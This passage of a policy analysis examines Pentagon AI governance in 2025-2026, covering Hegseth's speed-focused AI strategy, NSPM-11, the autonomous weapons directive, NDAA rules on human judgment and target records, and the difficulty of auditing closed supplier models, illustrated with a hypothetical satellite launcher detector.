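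The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by October 22. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) had already found in a 2024 evaluation that the AI office was overdue in writing an AI policy, which left the rest of the department unclear about the office's responsibilities.

The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on November 18, 2026. The announcement, which the trade site Soldier Systems (2026) reprinted, described the office's task as putting tools into warfighters' hands "at speed and scale" and did not mention Responsible AI.

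### The January strategy

Hegseth had made speed the priority on January 9, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Its section "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" requires the Pentagon to avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and to use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications. Neither requirement concerns whether anyone understands a model or can shut it down. Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles, but he ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

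He argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He says commercial models improve so quickly that troops should not have to use ones that are months or years old, and that the armed forces learn more by giving operators software and collecting feedback within days than by planning for years. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, likewise says in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

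Delay can lead to deaths. Suppose the army searches 10,000 scenes a month with a detector that produces 490 false alarms a month, and a new version would produce 245. If paperwork delays the new version by six months, officers have to deal with 1,470 extra false alarms (6 × 245), and some of those could end in strikes on fuel trucks.

But the army has to test the new version to learn whether it is better, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted to remove "blockers". He also told the AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to build a track record. If the staff learn the truth about 20 alerts before the next version arrives, and 18 of them were right, the detector's accuracy on those alerts is 90 percent. A detector that is right only 80 percent of the time would do at least that well in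 about one case out of five.

The strategy's measures of success could also affect officers. Hegseth ordered the AI office to measure how much AI systems are used and how much they contribute to missions, and said that funding for each system would depend largely on these figures. If a unit stopped using a detector that kept flagging gravel, the detector's usage figure would fall. Whether its mission figure made up for that would depend on whether anyone counted the false alarms.

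A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. That power seems to extend to the 2020 principles and the weapons directive, since both are department policy, although the strategy does not mention using it that way. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days of waiving the weapons directive and to give its reasons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A launcher detector on an intelligence staff's computer is probably outside the directive, so this rule would not cover a waiver of the detector's documentation requirements.

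Parts of the strategy could nevertheless help with traceability. Hegseth ordered the armed services to keep up-to-date catalogs of their data and give the AI office access to them. Better catalogs would make it easier to find out which satellite picture or intelligence file led to a recommendation, and how old it was. He also required AI suppliers to document their software's interfaces well enough for another company to connect to them, though such documents describe how the parts fit together, not what a model has learned.

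### NSPM-11 and the weapons directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum requires AI systems in use to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and to preserve clear lines of accountability. "Steerable" and "controllable" overlap with the Pentagon's "governable" principle, but people can steer a system without understanding it.

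Under NSPM-11, agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on without prior approval. A supplier therefore may not use the off switch on its own, a question the "governable" principle left open. The rule could also make a detector easier to trace, because a supplier could not suddenly replace a network whose behavior an officer has learned, and the records would match the version in use. The Pentagon would lose much of that benefit if it approved every update within 30 days, as the January strategy encourages.

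The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the weapons directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* asks for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to what it requires on human judgment and understanding.

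Senator Ruben Gallego, worried about the deadline, asked Hegseth in a letter how the new directive would prevent attacks on friendly troops, including those that follow "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" (Gallego, 2026). The 2023 directive covers such recommendations only within weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also treats the revision as a chance to clarify how the policy applies to AI used before anyone aims a weapon.

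Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less concerned. He told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons but thought Congress could usefully put the requirement for human judgment into law.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. The first claim goes further than the directive's 2023 text, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but allows some weapons to select and attack targets after a person has activated them. The second claim is legally true, but it means the officer is responsible for approving the software's recommendation without having any information to judge it by.

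### Human judgment in the defense bill

Congress has begun to write its own rules through the annual defense authorization act. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the fiscal 2027 version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and systems would have to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. NOTUS reports that the human judgment requirement would extend to using AI to plan attacks, so it could apply to decision-support systems outside weapons. But the bill does not define that judgment, so the phrase remains as vague as it is in the directive.

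The committee's most relevant demand is for records of "target selection data and logic". Unlike the planning worksheet, these records seem to concern individual targets. For the launcher detector, the data would be the satellite image. The "logic" could be a note that network version 4 gave the image a score of 92 and that the army had set the threshold at 90. That note would not explain the score. If Congress meant the reasons as well, the army would have to test each alert or use an interpretable model.

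The Senate version would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. A launcher detector's false alarms could go into it even if nobody had fired, as long as the staff found out about them and counted them as near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Another section would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding soldiers' skills, the problem Rosen and Anderson-Samways raised.

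The House committee's shorter version, approved on June 5, mostly directs the Pentagon to consider these subjects when it updates its policy. In the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would pass Congress. The rules will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes them.

Senator Adam Schiff's separate *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would help the officer more. It would require weapons that use AI to recommend or attack targets to follow the 2020 principles and the 2022 Pathway as they stood on January 1, 2025, so the January strategy could not redefine them for those weapons. Operators would receive timely information about "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs". A screen that met this requirement might show the officer that the image was a week old or half covered by cloud, and the officer could act on that information without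 knowing how the network worked.

Schiff's bill also calls for technology and data that are "explainable to the greatest extent possible by relevant personnel". This wording is close to the directive's, and it too leaves unclear whether anyone must be able to explain a single alert. The bill covers only weapon systems, so it would probably not apply to a detector on an intelligence staff's computer.

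A section of the fiscal 2026 act, described by Basumallik and colleagues, already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, including their documentation, testing and compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and by January 2028 the Pentagon must assess its "major" systems, defined as those that at least 500 people in the department use each year. A chatbot that helps thousands of clerks write letters would therefore have to be assessed, but a detector used by 40 analysts would not, even if its alerts led to air strikes.

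### Buying models that outsiders cannot audit

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. A company that sells a closed model usually keeps the parameters and training data secret. The principle calls for "auditable" data sources, but an auditor cannot inspect data the supplier withholds. This secrecy adds to the opacity caused by the mismatch that makes even a fully disclosed network hard to read.

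The problem had already reached GAO's survey, where an Air Force official reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. For a launcher detector, the difference might look like this:

| What the auditor wants to check | Detector trained by the army | Closed model from a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and labels used in training | Can inspect them | Depends on what the supplier discloses |
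| How it performs on new pictures | Can test it | Can test it, if the contract allows |
| Whether the version has changed | Can compare the parameters | May have to take the supplier's word |
| Which image led to an alert | Can log it | Can log it |

Tests can easily miss a model's faults when auditors don't know what data it was trained on. If all the launcher pictures used in training came from China, an auditor who knew that would test the model on pictures from elsewhere, but one who didn't might use more pictures from China and get excellent results. Releasing a model's parameters solves only part of this problem, because the developer can still keep the training data secret.

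However, the Pentagon controls the data it feeds into a model. It can record which reports it gave a language model for a target assessment, and when each report was last checked, even if the supplier reveals nothing about how the model was trained. In the Minab case, the reported failure concerned old intelligence about one site, which is the kind of data the Pentagon can trace itself.

The Pentagon could write stricter contracts that require suppliers to disclose where their training data came from, let government testers examine the model, and keep old versions available for investigators. But officials told GAO that the department was not prepared to share what it had learned from buying AI, because its policies did not require anyone to collect those lessons. In its review of federal AI purchases, GAO cited contract terms on data rights and testing as examples of the practices that agencies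 were missing.

The Pentagon has pressed suppliers much harder over how it may use their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In October Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge to the label. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* links the dispute to the clause in NSPM-11 that stops companies from disabling their systems. The dispute was about who sets the limits on a model's use, so the Pentagon could win completely without learning more about how Claude was trained.

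Hegseth's strategy requires "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services but has no comparable requirement for training data. It sets two primary criteria for buying models: how quickly the latest version can reach users and how well the model does on tests of objectivity. Opening its training data to the Pentagon's auditors would do little to help a supplier on either criterion.
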